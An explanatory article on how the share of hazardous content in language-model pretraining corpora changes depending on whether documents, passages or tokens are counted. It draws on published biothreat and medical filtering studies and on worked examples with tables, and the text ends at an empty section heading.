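# Counting hazardous content in training corpora by document, passage or token

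## Documents, passages and tokens in a training corpus

A language model first learns from a very large collection of text, its pretraining corpus, before its developer tunes it for conversation or other uses. Some developers filter this corpus to keep certain knowledge out of the model, such as knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon. These developers usually want to report what percentage of the corpus was hazardous, and that percentage depends heavily on whether they count documents, passages or tokens.

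A token is a word or word fragment, which a model reads and predicts one at a time. A research paper of 12,000 tokens might deal mostly with the history of a disease, the patients and the statistics, but include a 300-token methods paragraph with laboratory instructions that a biosecurity specialist would not want a model to learn. The paper adds one hazardous passage and 300 hazardous tokens, or 2.5% of its length, to the corpus. It also adds one hazardous document if a single such paragraph is enough to classify the whole paper as hazardous. All three counts are correct, but over hundreds of millions of documents they add up to very different totals. The gap also widens with document length, since the same paragraph would make up 0.2% of a 150,000-token textbook.

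Developers have published little that would let a reader tell these counts apart. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of filtering from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, noted that several makers of leading models had mentioned filtering harmful content from their pretraining data. None gave precise details of what they had removed, how, or how much.

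### From stored text to training blocks

A document is one record of the corpus as the developer stores it, such as a web page, a paper or sometimes a whole book. A passage is any contiguous stretch of a document, from a sentence to a few pages. Engineers call a passage a chunk when software cuts it to a fixed length. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on about 500 billion tokens of English web text in 409,935,485 documents, which is roughly 1,220 tokens, or about two printed pages, per document.

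Token counts depend on the choice of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens before training, even though tokens look like the most objective of the units. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used an existing model to label the medical tokens in a sample of text. Their own models used a different tokenizer, so they had to transfer the labels. When a medical token from the first tokenizer covered only part of a token from the second, they labelled the whole of the second token as medical. This rule is sensible and its effect is probably small, but it can only raise the count.

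The model then trains on blocks of equal length, because hardware handles those most efficiently. *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the common practice, in which software joins all the documents end to end, with a special marker after each, and cuts the string into blocks of the context length, the amount of text the model can take in at once. The paper's example has five documents of 14, 7, 5, 2 and 3 tokens and a block length of 8. Together the documents make 31 tokens, and the cuts fall after the 8th, 16th and 24th, inside the first three documents.

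Ding and colleagues propose a different method, which splits only documents longer than a block, then packs the pieces and the remaining whole documents into blocks. In the same example, the 14-token document splits into pieces of 8 and 6. The piece of 6 shares a block with the document of 2, the document of 5 shares one with the document of 3, and the document of 7 gets its own block. Both methods use four blocks, but packing splits one document, compared with three for plain joining.

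Real blocks are longer. Both O'Brien and colleagues and Rathi and Radford used 2,048 tokens, and Ding and colleagues found that most documents in a web corpus of about a billion pages are shorter than that. A typical block therefore holds several documents or parts of them, while the 12,000-token paper takes up six or seven blocks. The methods paragraph falls within one block, though with plain joining it has about a one-in-seven chance of being split between two. A split can destroy information, as in Ding and colleagues' example of a text that names a conference at the end of one block and its venue at the start of the next. A model cannot learn from that text where the conference took place. A split could also spoil a hazardous instruction, but developers would not want to rely on this.

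A model predicts each token by drawing on earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. In standard attention, a token can draw on an unrelated document earlier in the same block, as *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) points out. Some pipelines prevent this with a mask, and *Regret Pre-training* (2026) formally states the rule that no position may attend to a position in another document. *Trillion 7B Technical Report* (2025) describes such masks as typical but reports deliberately relaxing them so that text in two languages can share a context.

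Developers also choose which documents to put in the same block. *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) compares filling blocks at random from all sources, at random from a single source, and with documents that a search algorithm ranks as similar. The methods paragraph may therefore share a block with recipes, or with other papers on the same disease. By this stage, little separates one document from the next except the end marker and sometimes a mask.

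### Where a document begins and ends

The people who assemble a corpus decide what counts as one document, usually for reasons unrelated to hazard. They might store a digitised textbook as a single record or as one record per chapter. If a 20-chapter textbook has one hazardous paragraph, the first method gives one hazardous document, and the second gives one hazardous document and 19 clean ones.

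*Dolma* (2024), which presents an open corpus of three trillion tokens, compared three ways of turning Reddit discussions into documents: storing every post and comment separately, joining the comments of a thread into partial dialogues, or combining a post and all its comments into one document. A thread with one post and 39 comments becomes forty documents under the first format and one under the third. If one comment is hazardous, both formats produce one hazardous document, but the first also produces 39 clean ones. *Dolma* reports that models trained on the separate format performed better, and suggests that the longer formats may have brought in too many short and repeated comments. The format was chosen for training performance, but it would also have changed any count of hazardous and clean documents.

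The same is true of scientific text, though it is less obvious. For the last part of their training runs, O'Brien and colleagues used a smaller mixture that included 11.45 billion tokens from a collection of academic papers, split into 31,128,154 records. The records average just under 370 tokens, about the length of an abstract. If a complete paper runs to 5,000 tokens, at most about one record in fourteen can be a complete paper. A reader told that some percentage of "academic documents" is hazardous will probably imagine full papers with methods sections, but most of these records are not full papers.

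### What a filter does

A filter scores each item and removes those that score above a threshold. The score may be a count of terms from a blocklist, a list of words that cause the filter to remove a document or send it for closer review. It may also be a probability from a classifier, a smaller model trained to sort text. The threshold sets a trade-off between recall, the share of hazardous text that the filter catches, and precision, the share of caught text that is hazardous. A lower threshold catches more hazardous text but also more harmless text.

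A filter may score one unit of text and remove another. The classifier in O'Brien and colleagues' pipeline could take in at most 8,192 tokens, so the pipeline split longer documents into chunks and flagged the entire document if any chunk scored above the threshold. A rule that combines scores for the parts into one label for the whole is called an aggregation rule. This one is strict, and it is more likely to flag long documents because they have more chunks that could exceed the threshold.

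After scoring, the developer can remove text at any of the three levels. Removing a document deletes the whole record, so the example paper would lose 11,700 harmless tokens along with its 300 hazardous ones. Removing a passage cuts the paragraph, or the chunk that contains it, and leaves a gap in the remaining text. Removing individual tokens is finer still, and Rathi and Radford tested two ways of doing it.

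During training, a model predicts each token in a block from the text before it. The training procedure measures the error, called the loss, and adjusts the model to reduce it. In loss masking, the model still reads a hazardous token as context for later words, but the procedure ignores the error on that token, so the model gets no practice in producing it. In token removal, the procedure ignores the error and also replaces the token with a blank symbol, so the model never reads it. Masking keeps the surrounding sentences coherent, but Rathi and Radford suspected that it might also let the model build some internal picture of the masked material, because the model still reads it. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

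Neither method treats words as hazardous in isolation. The word "virus" may belong to virology or to computer security, depending on the context. Rathi and Radford also wanted their labels to cover spans of text, so that all three words in "insert the catheter" should count as medical, although "insert" and "the" are ordinary words. A count of hazardous tokens is therefore a count of tokens inside hazardous spans, and someone has to decide where each span begins and ends.

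### Why studies use stand-ins

The published experiments measure and remove proxies for dangerous text, in part because a public collection of actual dangerous text would help attackers. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) gave this reason in *The WMDP Benchmark*, which introduced the test that most of the biological work relies on. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) test has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. The questions cover knowledge that is a precursor to, closely related to, or a component of hazardous knowledge. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team removed sensitive and export-controlled material.

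WMDP-Bio is the biological part of the WMDP test. Li and colleagues meant the test partly for research on unlearning, the attempt to remove knowledge from a trained model, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses it for that purpose. Li and colleagues cautioned that a model that scores poorly probably lacks the knowledge a malicious user would need, but one that scores well is not necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows.

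The format also lets a model score above chance without knowing the answers. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, where random guessing among four options would score 25%. They set aside 405 questions that three other models all answered correctly without seeing the question, and kept 868 as a more robust subset.

Researchers need labelled text as well as questions to filter a corpus. O'Brien and colleagues use the term biothreat proxy for dual-use biology that is close to the dangerous kind but not part of it. Their main examples were 24,453 papers of proxy material and 66,360 papers of general biology, taken from the collections that accompany WMDP. The proxy set includes the papers from which the test's questions came. A question may rest on a single finding, but the label covers the whole paper, so the classifier learns from examples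 labelled by document.

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous content because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities. Medicine was their forget domain, the knowledge that the filter should keep out, and their retain domain, which the filter should leave intact, included neighbouring biology. They drew the border by looking at the topics in medical examinations. They counted symptoms, treatments, human physiology and virology as medicine, but not psychiatry, epidemiology or childcare. Counting epidemiology as medicine would have raised the medical share of their corpus without any change to the text.

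A figure for proxy text therefore describes a wider and milder category than the one that worries developers. Medical text is also common on the web, presumably much more so than dangerous text. The percentages in these studies are much better evidence of how changing the unit affects counts and filters than of how much dangerous text a corpus holds.

### What a prevalence figure may need to answer

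People ask how much hazardous content a corpus holds for at least three different reasons.

One reason to count documents is to plan a review, because reviewers, human or automatic, work through documents. A person who opens the example paper has to find the hazardous paragraph, judge it and decide what to do with the rest. Even automatic review takes time at this scale. O'Brien and colleagues needed about a day and a half on 80 specialised processors for a complete filtering run, although their blocklist had already ruled out closer review for most documents.

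Another reason to count is to learn how much text a filter removes, including harmless text in the same records as hazardous text. This matters most to a developer who wants the model to remain good at ordinary biology. Removing text need not shorten training. O'Brien and colleagues trained every model on 550 billion tokens by letting the filtered runs repeat a small part of their data after one complete pass.

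The third reason concerns how much hazardous text the model is exposed to during training. This applies to all corpora, including filtered ones, where the exposure comes from whatever the filter missed. If the corpus contains three copies of the example paper, or if training passes over the corpus twice, the model trains on the same 300-token paragraph more than once, and a developer has to decide whether to count it once or each time.

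## How one corpus yields four different percentages

Suppose a developer collects one million documents: 990,000 web pages of 1,000 tokens each, 9,900 research papers of 8,000 tokens and 100 books of 150,000 tokens. One hundred of the web pages are entirely hazardous, and 500 of the papers and 50 of the books each contain one hazardous passage of 400 tokens in otherwise harmless text. These hypothetical rates are probably much too high, especially for the books, but they keep the arithmetic simple.

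The calculations assume perfect labels, but real labellers make mistakes, and those mistakes also depend on the unit. To count passages, the developer cuts every document into 500-token chunks. At first, each 400-token passage falls within a single chunk.

| | Web pages | Papers | Books | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 990,000 | 9,900 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Tokens | 990,000,000 | 79,200,000 | 15,000,000 | 1,084,200,000 |
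| 500-token chunks | 1,980,000 | 158,400 | 30,000 | 2,168,400 |
| Hazardous documents | 100 | 500 | 50 | 650 |
| Hazardous chunks | 200 | 500 | 50 | 750 |
| Hazardous tokens | 100,000 | 200,000 | 20,000 | 320,000 |
| All tokens in hazardous documents | 100,000 | 4,000,000 | 7,500,000 | 11,600,000 |

### The four formulas

A document or a chunk counts as hazardous if it contains any hazardous text. The totals in the table then give four percentages:

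- Document prevalence = hazardous documents ÷ all documents = 650 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.065%
- Passage prevalence = hazardous chunks ÷ all chunks = 750 ÷ 2,168,400 = 0.035%
- Token prevalence = hazardous tokens ÷ all tokens = 320,000 ÷ 1,084,200,000 = 0.030%
- Removed share, for a filter that deletes whole documents = tokens in hazardous documents ÷ all tokens = 11,600,000 ÷ 1,084,200,000 = 1.07%

The largest of the four percentages is 36 times the smallest. The books account for most of the difference. They contain 6% of the hazardous tokens but 65% of the text the filter deletes. Of the 11.6 million deleted tokens, 97% are harmless.

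The share of tokens removed depends on the filter as well as the corpus. If the filter deleted only the 750 hazardous chunks, it would remove 375,000 tokens, or 0.035% of the corpus. If it deleted only hazardous tokens, the share removed would equal token prevalence.

Researchers who study filtering often use the removed share or the share that remains. Rathi and Radford set their filter thresholds to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, counted the tokens that common quality filters kept in a sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A filter that kept only English pages left 28.2% of the tokens, and one that dropped repetitive pages left 45.3%.

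### Two equations that link them

The tokens in hazardous documents equal the number of those documents times their mean length. All the tokens in the corpus equal the number of all documents times their mean length. Dividing one by the other gives:

removed share = document prevalence × (mean length of hazardous documents ÷ mean length of all documents)

In the example, hazardous documents average 17,846 tokens and all documents average 1,084, so the length ratio is about 16.5. Multiplying 0.065% by 16.5 gives 1.07%.

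Token prevalence follows from the removed share, because every hazardous token lies in some hazardous document:

token prevalence = removed share × hazardous fraction of the deleted text

The deleted text has 320,000 hazardous tokens out of 11.6 million, a hazardous fraction of 2.76%. Multiplying 1.07% by 2.76% gives 0.030%.

The equation needs this fraction for the deleted text as a whole. Averaging over documents gives the wrong value because a short page counts as much as a book. The web pages are 100% hazardous, the papers 5% and the books 0.27%, and the average over all 650 documents is 19%. Using 19% in the equation would give a token prevalence of 0.21%, about seven times too high.

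Putting the two equations together removes the need for the removed share:

token prevalence = document prevalence × (mean hazardous tokens per hazardous document ÷ mean length of all documents)

Hazardous documents in the example contain 492 hazardous tokens on average, a little under half the length of an average document, so token prevalence is a little under half of document prevalence. Token prevalence can also exceed document prevalence. If the only hazardous document were a book that was hazardous throughout, document prevalence would be 0.0001% and token prevalence 0.014%.

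With perfect labels, token prevalence cannot exceed the share of tokens a document filter removes. If all chunks have equal length, passage prevalence lies between the two, because a hazardous chunk may include some harmless text but never extends beyond a hazardous document. Document prevalence can fall anywhere in this order.

The equation with the length ratio holds for any filter that deletes whole documents, including quality filters, for which real figures exist. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) reports the number of documents and the size of each source in a corpus of openly licensed text, before and after cleaning. Cleaning removed 87% of the web pages but 78% of the web text, so the removed pages were shorter than average. It removed 68% of the source-code records but 95% of the code, so the removed records were longer than average. These comparisons are approximate because some of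 the cleaning also trimmed text inside documents that stayed, but they show that the ratio can be above or below one.

### Changing one thing at a time

Some changes to the example alter only how the developer stores, cuts or labels the text, while others alter the text itself. The table shows the result of making each change to the original example. The removed share is always for a filter that deletes whole documents.

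| Change | Document prevalence | Removed share | Passage prevalence | Token prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.065% | 1.07% | 0.035% | 0.030% |
| Each book becomes 15 chapters | 0.065% | 0.42% | 0.035% | 0.030% |
| Every 400-token passage straddles two chunks | 0.065% | 1.07% | 0.060% | 0.030% |
| A document counts only if at least 1% hazardous | 0.060% | 0.38% | 0.035% | 0.030% |
| A document counts only if at least 10% hazardous | 0.010% | 0.009% | 0.035% | 0.030% |
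| Five hazardous passages in each hazardous paper | 0.065% | 1.07% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| One million harmless 50-token records added | 0.033% | 1.02% | 0.024% | 0.028% |
| Every paper repeated six times | 0.30% | 2.13% | 0.11% | 0.089% |
| Ten times as many books, half still hazardous | 0.11% | 6.49% | 0.049% | 0.041% |

If the developer stores each book as 15 chapters of 10,000 tokens, the number of documents rises to 1,001,400. The number of hazardous documents stays at 650 because each hazardous passage lies in one chapter, so document prevalence barely changes. The removed share drops by 60% because the filter deletes one chapter instead of a whole book. Passage and token prevalence stay the same because the chapters divide evenly into 500-token chunks. Document prevalence would rise noticeably only if books had hazardous passages in several chapters, because each of those chapters would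 count separately.

*The Pile*, a corpus from EleutherAI (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021), joined all of a week's messages from one Ubuntu support chat channel into a single document, while *The Common Pile v0.1* made a document from each channel's messages for one day. Based on the published sizes, documents averaged about 204,000 tokens in the weekly version and 5,600 in the daily one. Splitting weeks into days can explain at most a sevenfold drop, so the two collections must also differ in other ways, perhaps in which channels they cover. A filter that deletes a whole document over one bad message would remove much more harmless conversation from the weekly logs.

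Passage prevalence depends on chunk size because a single 400-token hazardous passage makes the whole chunk count as hazardous, however long the chunk is. The next table shows the same corpus cut at five chunk sizes, assuming that each hazardous passage touches as few chunks as possible. Each document shorter than the chunk size forms one short chunk.

| Chunk size in tokens | All chunks | Hazardous chunks | Passage prevalence | Removed share if the filter deletes chunks |
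|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,842,000 | 3,200 | 0.030% | 0.030% |
| 500 | 2,168,400 | 750 | 0.035% | 0.035% |
| 1,000 | 1,084,200 | 650 | 0.060% | 0.060% |
| 2,000 | 1,037,100 | 650 | 0.063% | 0.11% |
| 8,000 | 1,001,800 | 650 | 0.065% | 0.42% |

Increasing the chunk length from 500 to 1,000 tokens halves the number of chunks but reduces the number of hazardous ones only from 750 to 650, because each hazardous web page goes from two chunks to one while each paper and book keeps its single hazardous chunk. Passage prevalence therefore rises by about 70%. Beyond 1,000 tokens it hardly changes, because almost all the documents are web pages, which already take up the minimum of one chunk each. With chunks longer than any document, passage prevalence equals document prevalence, and with chunks of one token it equals token prevalence. A reported passage prevalence could thus lie almost anywhere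 between document and token prevalence, depending on a chunk length that the developer may have chosen to suit a classifier.

The removed share in the last column keeps rising after passage prevalence levels off because hazardous chunks are longer than the average chunk once most chunks are short web pages and a few are long pieces of papers and books. The length ratio described earlier for documents applies here to chunks.

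Software that cuts text every 500 tokens often cuts in the middle of a paragraph. A 400-token passage that starts at a random position will cross a chunk boundary about four times in five, so passages are unlikely to fit inside single chunks, as they do in the original example, unless the developer cuts at paragraph breaks. If every passage in the papers and books straddles two chunks, the number of hazardous chunks rises from 750 to 1,300, and passage prevalence rises from 0.035% to 0.060%. With random starting positions, passage prevalence is about 0.055%. The other three figures do not change. In general, a passage of L tokens that starts at random touches 1 + (L − 1) ÷ C chunks of C tokens on average.

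Straddling chunk boundaries also makes it unlikely that smaller chunks will bring passage prevalence all the way down to token prevalence. With 100-token chunks, random placement gives about 0.035%, compared with 0.030% for perfect alignment, because each passage usually spills over into a fifth chunk.

A developer may set a minimum hazardous fraction so that one paragraph does not make a whole document count as hazardous. With a 1% minimum, the papers still count, since they are 5% hazardous, but the books, at 0.27%, do not. Document prevalence falls from 0.065% to 0.060%. The removed share falls by almost two-thirds because the filter no longer deletes any books, but 20,000 hazardous tokens stay in the corpus.

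At a minimum of 10%, only the web pages count. The removed share falls to 0.009%, lower than token prevalence, and 69% of the hazardous tokens remain. Multiplying the removed share by the hazardous fraction of the deleted text now gives only the hazardous tokens that the filter caught, so the developer has to add the ones it missed to get token prevalence. Passage and token prevalence don't change, since the rule applies only to documents.

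The effect of this rule also depends on how the books are stored. A 10,000-token chapter with one hazardous passage is 4% hazardous, so it meets the 1% minimum, though the whole book did not. Splitting the books into chapters would therefore raise the removed share from 0.38% to 0.42%. The same split lowered the share under the original rule, where any hazardous passage was enough.

Document prevalence does not depend on how much hazardous text each document contains. If each hazardous paper had five hazardous passages in separate chunks, token prevalence would more than triple, from 0.030% to 0.10%, but document prevalence and the removed share would stay the same. The developer would detect the change only by examining the text within the papers.

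Document prevalence depends on the number of short harmless records. Adding a million 50-token records, such as empty forum posts or page stubs, would cut it in half while making the corpus less than 5% larger. The result therefore depends on whether the developer counts before or after cleaning. The pipeline behind *The Common Pile v0.1* dropped documents below a minimum length that varied by source. Such a step raises document prevalence without making the remaining text more hazardous.

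Repetition raises all four figures. Developers often train several times on sources they consider valuable, and only figures that count the repeats describe what the model is trained on. *The Common Pile v0.1* uses a training mixture with six passes over its largest set of academic papers, one over Project Gutenberg, an online collection of digitised books, and a quarter of a pass over the patents. If the developer in the example included all the papers six times, document prevalence would rise from 0.065% to 0.30% and token prevalence from 0.030% to 0.089%. Document prevalence rises more because papers make up most of the hazardous documents but only about 1% of all documents, so repeating them adds many hazardous documents but increases the total only slightly.

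### How long real documents are

The lengths in the example are close to real ones. Gao and colleagues published the mean document size for each source in the Pile and the number of tokens per byte under the GPT-2 tokenizer. Multiplying the two gives a mean length in tokens. The published token totals for the Common Pile include repeated passes over the data, so the lengths below are those totals divided by the number of passes and then by the number of documents after filtering. The totals work out to one token for every four bytes in every source, so they are estimates rather than actual counts.

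| Source | Gao and colleagues | *The Common Pile v0.1* |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 1,020 | 2,100 |
| Abstracts (PubMed; arXiv) | 290 | 240 |
| Question-and-answer pages from Stack Exchange | 760 | 720 |
| Biomedical papers from PubMed Central | 9,700 | 9,600 |
| Papers from arXiv | 16,900 | 16,000 |
| Books from Project Gutenberg | 109,000 | 90,000 |
| All documents | 1,780 | 1,970 |

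The average length of papers is nearly the same in the two corpora, although the corpora are more than four years apart and their compilers converted the arXiv papers with different software. The average length of web pages differs, and cleaning seems to be one reason. Before filtering, web pages in the Common Pile averaged about 1,270 tokens by the same estimate, close to the roughly 1,220 per document in the corpus that O'Brien and colleagues used. Cleaning removed mostly shorter pages, which raised the average to 2,100.

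Papers of 8,000 tokens and books of 150,000 are also realistic. The largest academic source in the Common Pile, a set of 6.1 million full-text papers, averages about 7,500 tokens per paper, and the largest book collection in the Pile averages 137,000 per book. The example's share of books is less realistic. Books make up 1.4% of its tokens, while the three book collections in the Pile make up about 14% of its text before repetition. Giving the example ten times as many books brings them to 12% of its tokens and raises the removed share to 6.5%, about 160 times the token prevalence. This result assumes, implausibly, that half of all books have a hazardous passage, but any rate well above zero would have a similar, smaller effect.

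A record from a book collection may not be a whole book. The Directory of Open Access Books lists about 94,000 titles, but the Common Pile has 474,445 records from it before filtering, and those left after filtering average 7,400 tokens. Most of these records must be parts of books. The Biodiversity Heritage Library, a digital archive of books and journals on natural history, has 42 million records in the corpus that average under 600 tokens, about the length of a single scanned page. Cleaning removed 64% of these records and about 64% of the text, as expected when the removed and remaining records are similar in length.

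Even the total number of documents in a corpus can be uncertain. *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022) lists 211,043,181 documents and 825 GiB of text, both before any source is repeated to give it more weight, which would make the average document 4.1 KiB. Gao and colleagues give an average of 5.91 KiB for the same corpus. Dividing the size of each source in their paper by its mean document size and adding the results gives about 146 million documents before repetition and 223 million after it. The datasheet's document count therefore probably includes repeated documents, while its size figure does not. Dividing a count of unrepeated hazardous documents by 211 million would then give a document prevalence about 30% too low.

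### When the figures agree

If every document has the same length and is either wholly hazardous or wholly harmless, all four percentages are equal. The web pages in the example meet both conditions. Of the 990,000 web pages, 100 are hazardous, or 0.010%, and 0.010% of their chunks and tokens are hazardous too. Real web pages vary in length and sometimes cover several topics, but short pages about one topic come close to meeting the conditions. Abstracts do too, because a 290-token abstract has little room for harmless text around a hazardous passage.

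Papers break only the second condition, because in the example they all have the same length. Their document prevalence and removed share (the share of text in hazardous documents) are both 5.1%, while their passage prevalence is 0.32% and their token prevalence 0.25%. The gap is wider for books, with document prevalence and removed share both at 50%, passage prevalence at 0.17% and token prevalence at 0.13%. Document prevalence and removed share differ only when a corpus contains documents of different lengths and hazardous text is more common in the long ones or in the short ones. The two figures are therefore equal within each of the three sources, but in the combined corpus the removed share is 16 times the document prevalence.

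Compilations, such as chat logs, conference proceedings or minutes of meetings, tend to widen the gap between the percentages more than papers on the same topic would, because they are long and the text around a hazardous passage may be unrelated to it. In the Common Pile, each UK parliament record covers a whole sitting, and the records average about 50,000 tokens.

If a filter deletes a whole document because of one 400-token hazardous passage, it removes about 2.5 tokens per hazardous token for an average Common Crawl page in the Pile, 24 for a PubMed Central paper, 270 for a Project Gutenberg book and 510 for a week of Ubuntu chat. Any developer can calculate these ratios from document lengths alone, but only by assuming that each document contains a single 400-token hazardous passage. To use a measured hazardous fraction instead, someone has to label the text inside the documents.

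## What published counts of real corpora show

Rathi and Radford labelled the text inside documents for their experiments on medicine, and an appendix to their paper gives counts in both documents and tokens. About 23% of the documents had no medical tokens, about 40% had some but no more than 10%, and about 37% had more than 10%. A separate classifier that scored whole documents flagged 18% of them as medical, but only half of the tokens in the flagged documents were medical.

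The appendix does not name the corpus, but it is presumably FineWeb-Edu, the collection of educational web pages on which the researchers trained their models. They chose it because even their largest models (1.8 billion parameters) did poorly on medical tests after training on ordinary FineWeb. All these percentages would probably be lower for ordinary web text.

### Three cut-offs for a medical document

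A developer could report three very different document prevalences from these counts. The share of medical documents is 77% if one medical token is enough, 37% if more than a tenth of the document has to be medical, and 18% going by the document classifier's labels.

The 40% of documents with only a little medical text account for most of the difference between the first two figures. One of Rathi and Radford's examples is an article about hydroponic farming that mentions food poisoning in one sentence. It would probably fall in this group, and few people would call it a medical document.

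The published counts also give a range for how much harmless text a filter would delete at each cut-off. Calculating this range requires assuming that the documents in each group have the same average length, that every document the classifier flagged is more than 10% medical, and that the methods behind the different figures agree on which tokens are medical.

The flagged documents then hold 18% of all tokens. Half of those tokens are medical, which is 9% of the corpus. Another 19% of documents are more than 10% medical but not flagged, so they add between 1.9% and 19%. Documents with a little medical text add at most 4%. Token prevalence is therefore between 11% and 32%. The last two columns of the table are shares of all tokens in the corpus.

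| The filter deletes a document if | Documents deleted | Harmless text deleted | Medical text left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has any medical token | 77% | 45–66% | None |
| It is more than 10% medical | 37% | 9–26% | Up to 4% |
| The document classifier flags it | 18% | 9% | 2–23% |

The first rule catches all the medical text, but it also deletes harmless text amounting to roughly half of the corpus or more. The classifier deletes much less harmless text, but it could leave in more medical text than it removes. Rathi and Radford also concluded from the distribution that a document filter can match a token filter only by deleting very many documents or by letting a lot of medical text through.

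The ranges are wide because the appendix gives only a few points of the distribution. When Rathi and Radford later compared several token classifiers, they set each one to remove 20% of all tokens. They chose that figure to make the comparison fair, so it is not a measurement, although it falls inside the 11–32% range.

The finding that flagged documents are half medical also depends on how the researchers defined a medical token. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, and picked out 600 related to medicine. They counted a token as medical if at least two of these features responded strongly to it, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens if at least one of the features responded to them at all. They set these cut-offs mostly by looking at the results, and a stricter rule would have put the medical share of flagged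 documents below half.

The 23% and 37% come from a smaller classifier trained on those labels. The 23% is particularly sensitive to labelling errors, because a single mislabelled token can move a document out of the group with no medical text.

Even so, a hazardous fraction of one half is far higher than the 2.76% in the previous section's hypothetical corpus. Medicine is a common subject, and a web page that a classifier recognises as medical is usually about medicine throughout, unlike a paper with one hazardous paragraph. A filter that removes such papers would probably delete more harmless text for each hazardous token than a filter for medical pages.

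### What a biothreat filter removed

O'Brien and colleagues give the most detailed figures for biology, but they counted only documents. Their filter begins with a blocklist. To build it, they had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, pick out scientific terms from 15,231 papers of biothreat-proxy material and then recheck each term for relevance. They kept a term only if proxy papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in their labelled biology papers, which left 6,178 terms.

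The software searches every document for these terms and keeps those with fewer than two. It sends the rest to a classifier, a version of ModernBERT-Large that the team trained on 198,184 labelled documents, and deletes those that score above a threshold.

O'Brien and colleagues also ran a simpler version without the classifier, which deleted every document with two or more blocklist terms. They applied their filters to the pretraining corpus of web pages and to the smaller mixture of about 89 million documents used for annealing, the last part of training.

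| Filter | Pretraining documents removed | Annealing documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist alone | 8.42% | 9.36% |
| Blocklist, then classifier with a threshold of 0.0105 | No figure | 4.96% |
| Blocklist, then classifier with a threshold of 0.5 | 0.94% | 2.02% |

O'Brien and colleagues trained one model with the middle filter in both phases, but their list of released models gives no percentage for its pretraining documents. The version of the study they published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, repeats the figures for the blocklist alone and the 4.96%.

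In the pretraining corpus, the blocklist alone removed about 34.5 million documents, and the filter with the 0.5 threshold removed about 3.9 million. Both counts cover the same text in the same unit, so the ninefold difference comes from the filter. In the annealing mixture, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.0105 multiplied the share of documents removed by about 2.5. At 0.0105, the pipeline removes even documents that the classifier gives little more than a 1% chance of being proxy material. O'Brien and colleagues chose to set their main filters to remove too much rather than too little.

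None of these percentages is therefore a good estimate of the document prevalence of biothreat proxies. O'Brien and colleagues believe that their filters have a high false-positive rate. They did not measure accuracy on the training corpora, because labelling enough of that text would have been very difficult. Instead, they printed some randomly chosen documents that the filter with the 0.0105 threshold removed. These include a news story about oil prices during the Covid pandemic, a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying. Others, such as a paper on the genetics of hepatitis B infection, are closer to what the filter targets.

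Even the comparison between the two collections depends on the filter. The blocklist alone flags 9.36% of documents in the annealing mixture and 8.42% in the web corpus. With the 0.5 threshold, the annealing mixture's share is more than twice the web corpus's. The second comparison is probably closer to the truth, since the annealing mixture has much more scientific text. The blocklist also flags web pages that mention an epidemic in passing, which may hide the difference.

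Short records further reduce the annealing percentages. The mixture includes 28.6 million instruction exercises, such as brief translation tasks. The exercises average about 290 tokens and make up 32% of the documents but only 17% of the tokens. Nearly all the removed documents came from the academic and web sources, so leaving the exercises out of the denominator would raise the 4.96% to about 7%. If every removed document had come from the academic records, the filter would have removed 14% of those records.

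O'Brien and colleagues also replaced the documents that this filter removed from the annealing mixture. The replacements contained blocklist terms but passed the classifier, which kept the amount of scientific text about the same. The 4.96% therefore does not measure how much the mixture shrank.

### Estimating the share of tokens

Converting these percentages to the share of text removed requires the mean length of the removed documents. These are probably longer than average, because a long document has more chances to contain two blocklist terms.

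The operation counts that O'Brien and colleagues published allow a rough estimate of how many tokens the classifier processed. They estimate that running it took 6.92 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations for the pretraining corpus and 7.77 × 10¹⁸ for the annealing mixture, and that a model needs about two operations per parameter per token. ModernBERT-Large has 395 million parameters, according to Rathi and Radford, so it would need about 790 million operations per token. Dividing the totals by this number gives about 88 billion tokens for the pretraining corpus and 9.8 billion for the annealing mixture.

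The classifier reads only the documents that the blocklist flags, so these are estimates of the total length of the flagged documents:

| | Pretraining | Annealing |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged documents as a share of all documents | 8.42% | 9.36% |
| Flagged documents as a share of all tokens (estimate) | 18% | 20% |
| Mean length of a flagged document (estimate) | 2,540 tokens | 1,180 tokens |
| Mean length of all documents | 1,220 tokens | 560 tokens |

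In both collections, the flagged documents are about twice as long as the average document, so the blocklist alone would have removed about twice as large a share of tokens as of documents.

The average document lengths of the annealing sources are a partial check on the estimate. Flagged documents of average length would hold 6% of the mixture's tokens if they were all academic records and 20% if they were all web pages. The estimate is at the top of this range, which makes sense if flagged documents are longer than others from the same source.

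The estimate could still be wrong, because it assumes that O'Brien and colleagues used the rate of two operations per parameter for the classifier. The estimated shares would be too high if their software padded short documents with blank tokens, since some of the classifier's computation would have gone to processing the padding. O'Brien and colleagues released the training mixtures and the filtering code, so anyone with enough computing power could replace the estimate with an exact count.

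Even an exact count of flagged documents would not give the share of tokens that are proxy material. A flagged document of 2,540 tokens might be entirely about virology or might be a town history that mentions an old epidemic. Measuring that share would require labelling the text inside a sample of the flagged documents, as Rathi and Radford did for medicine. None of the studies described here has counted biothreat text in more than one unit on the same corpus.

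### Toxic web pages

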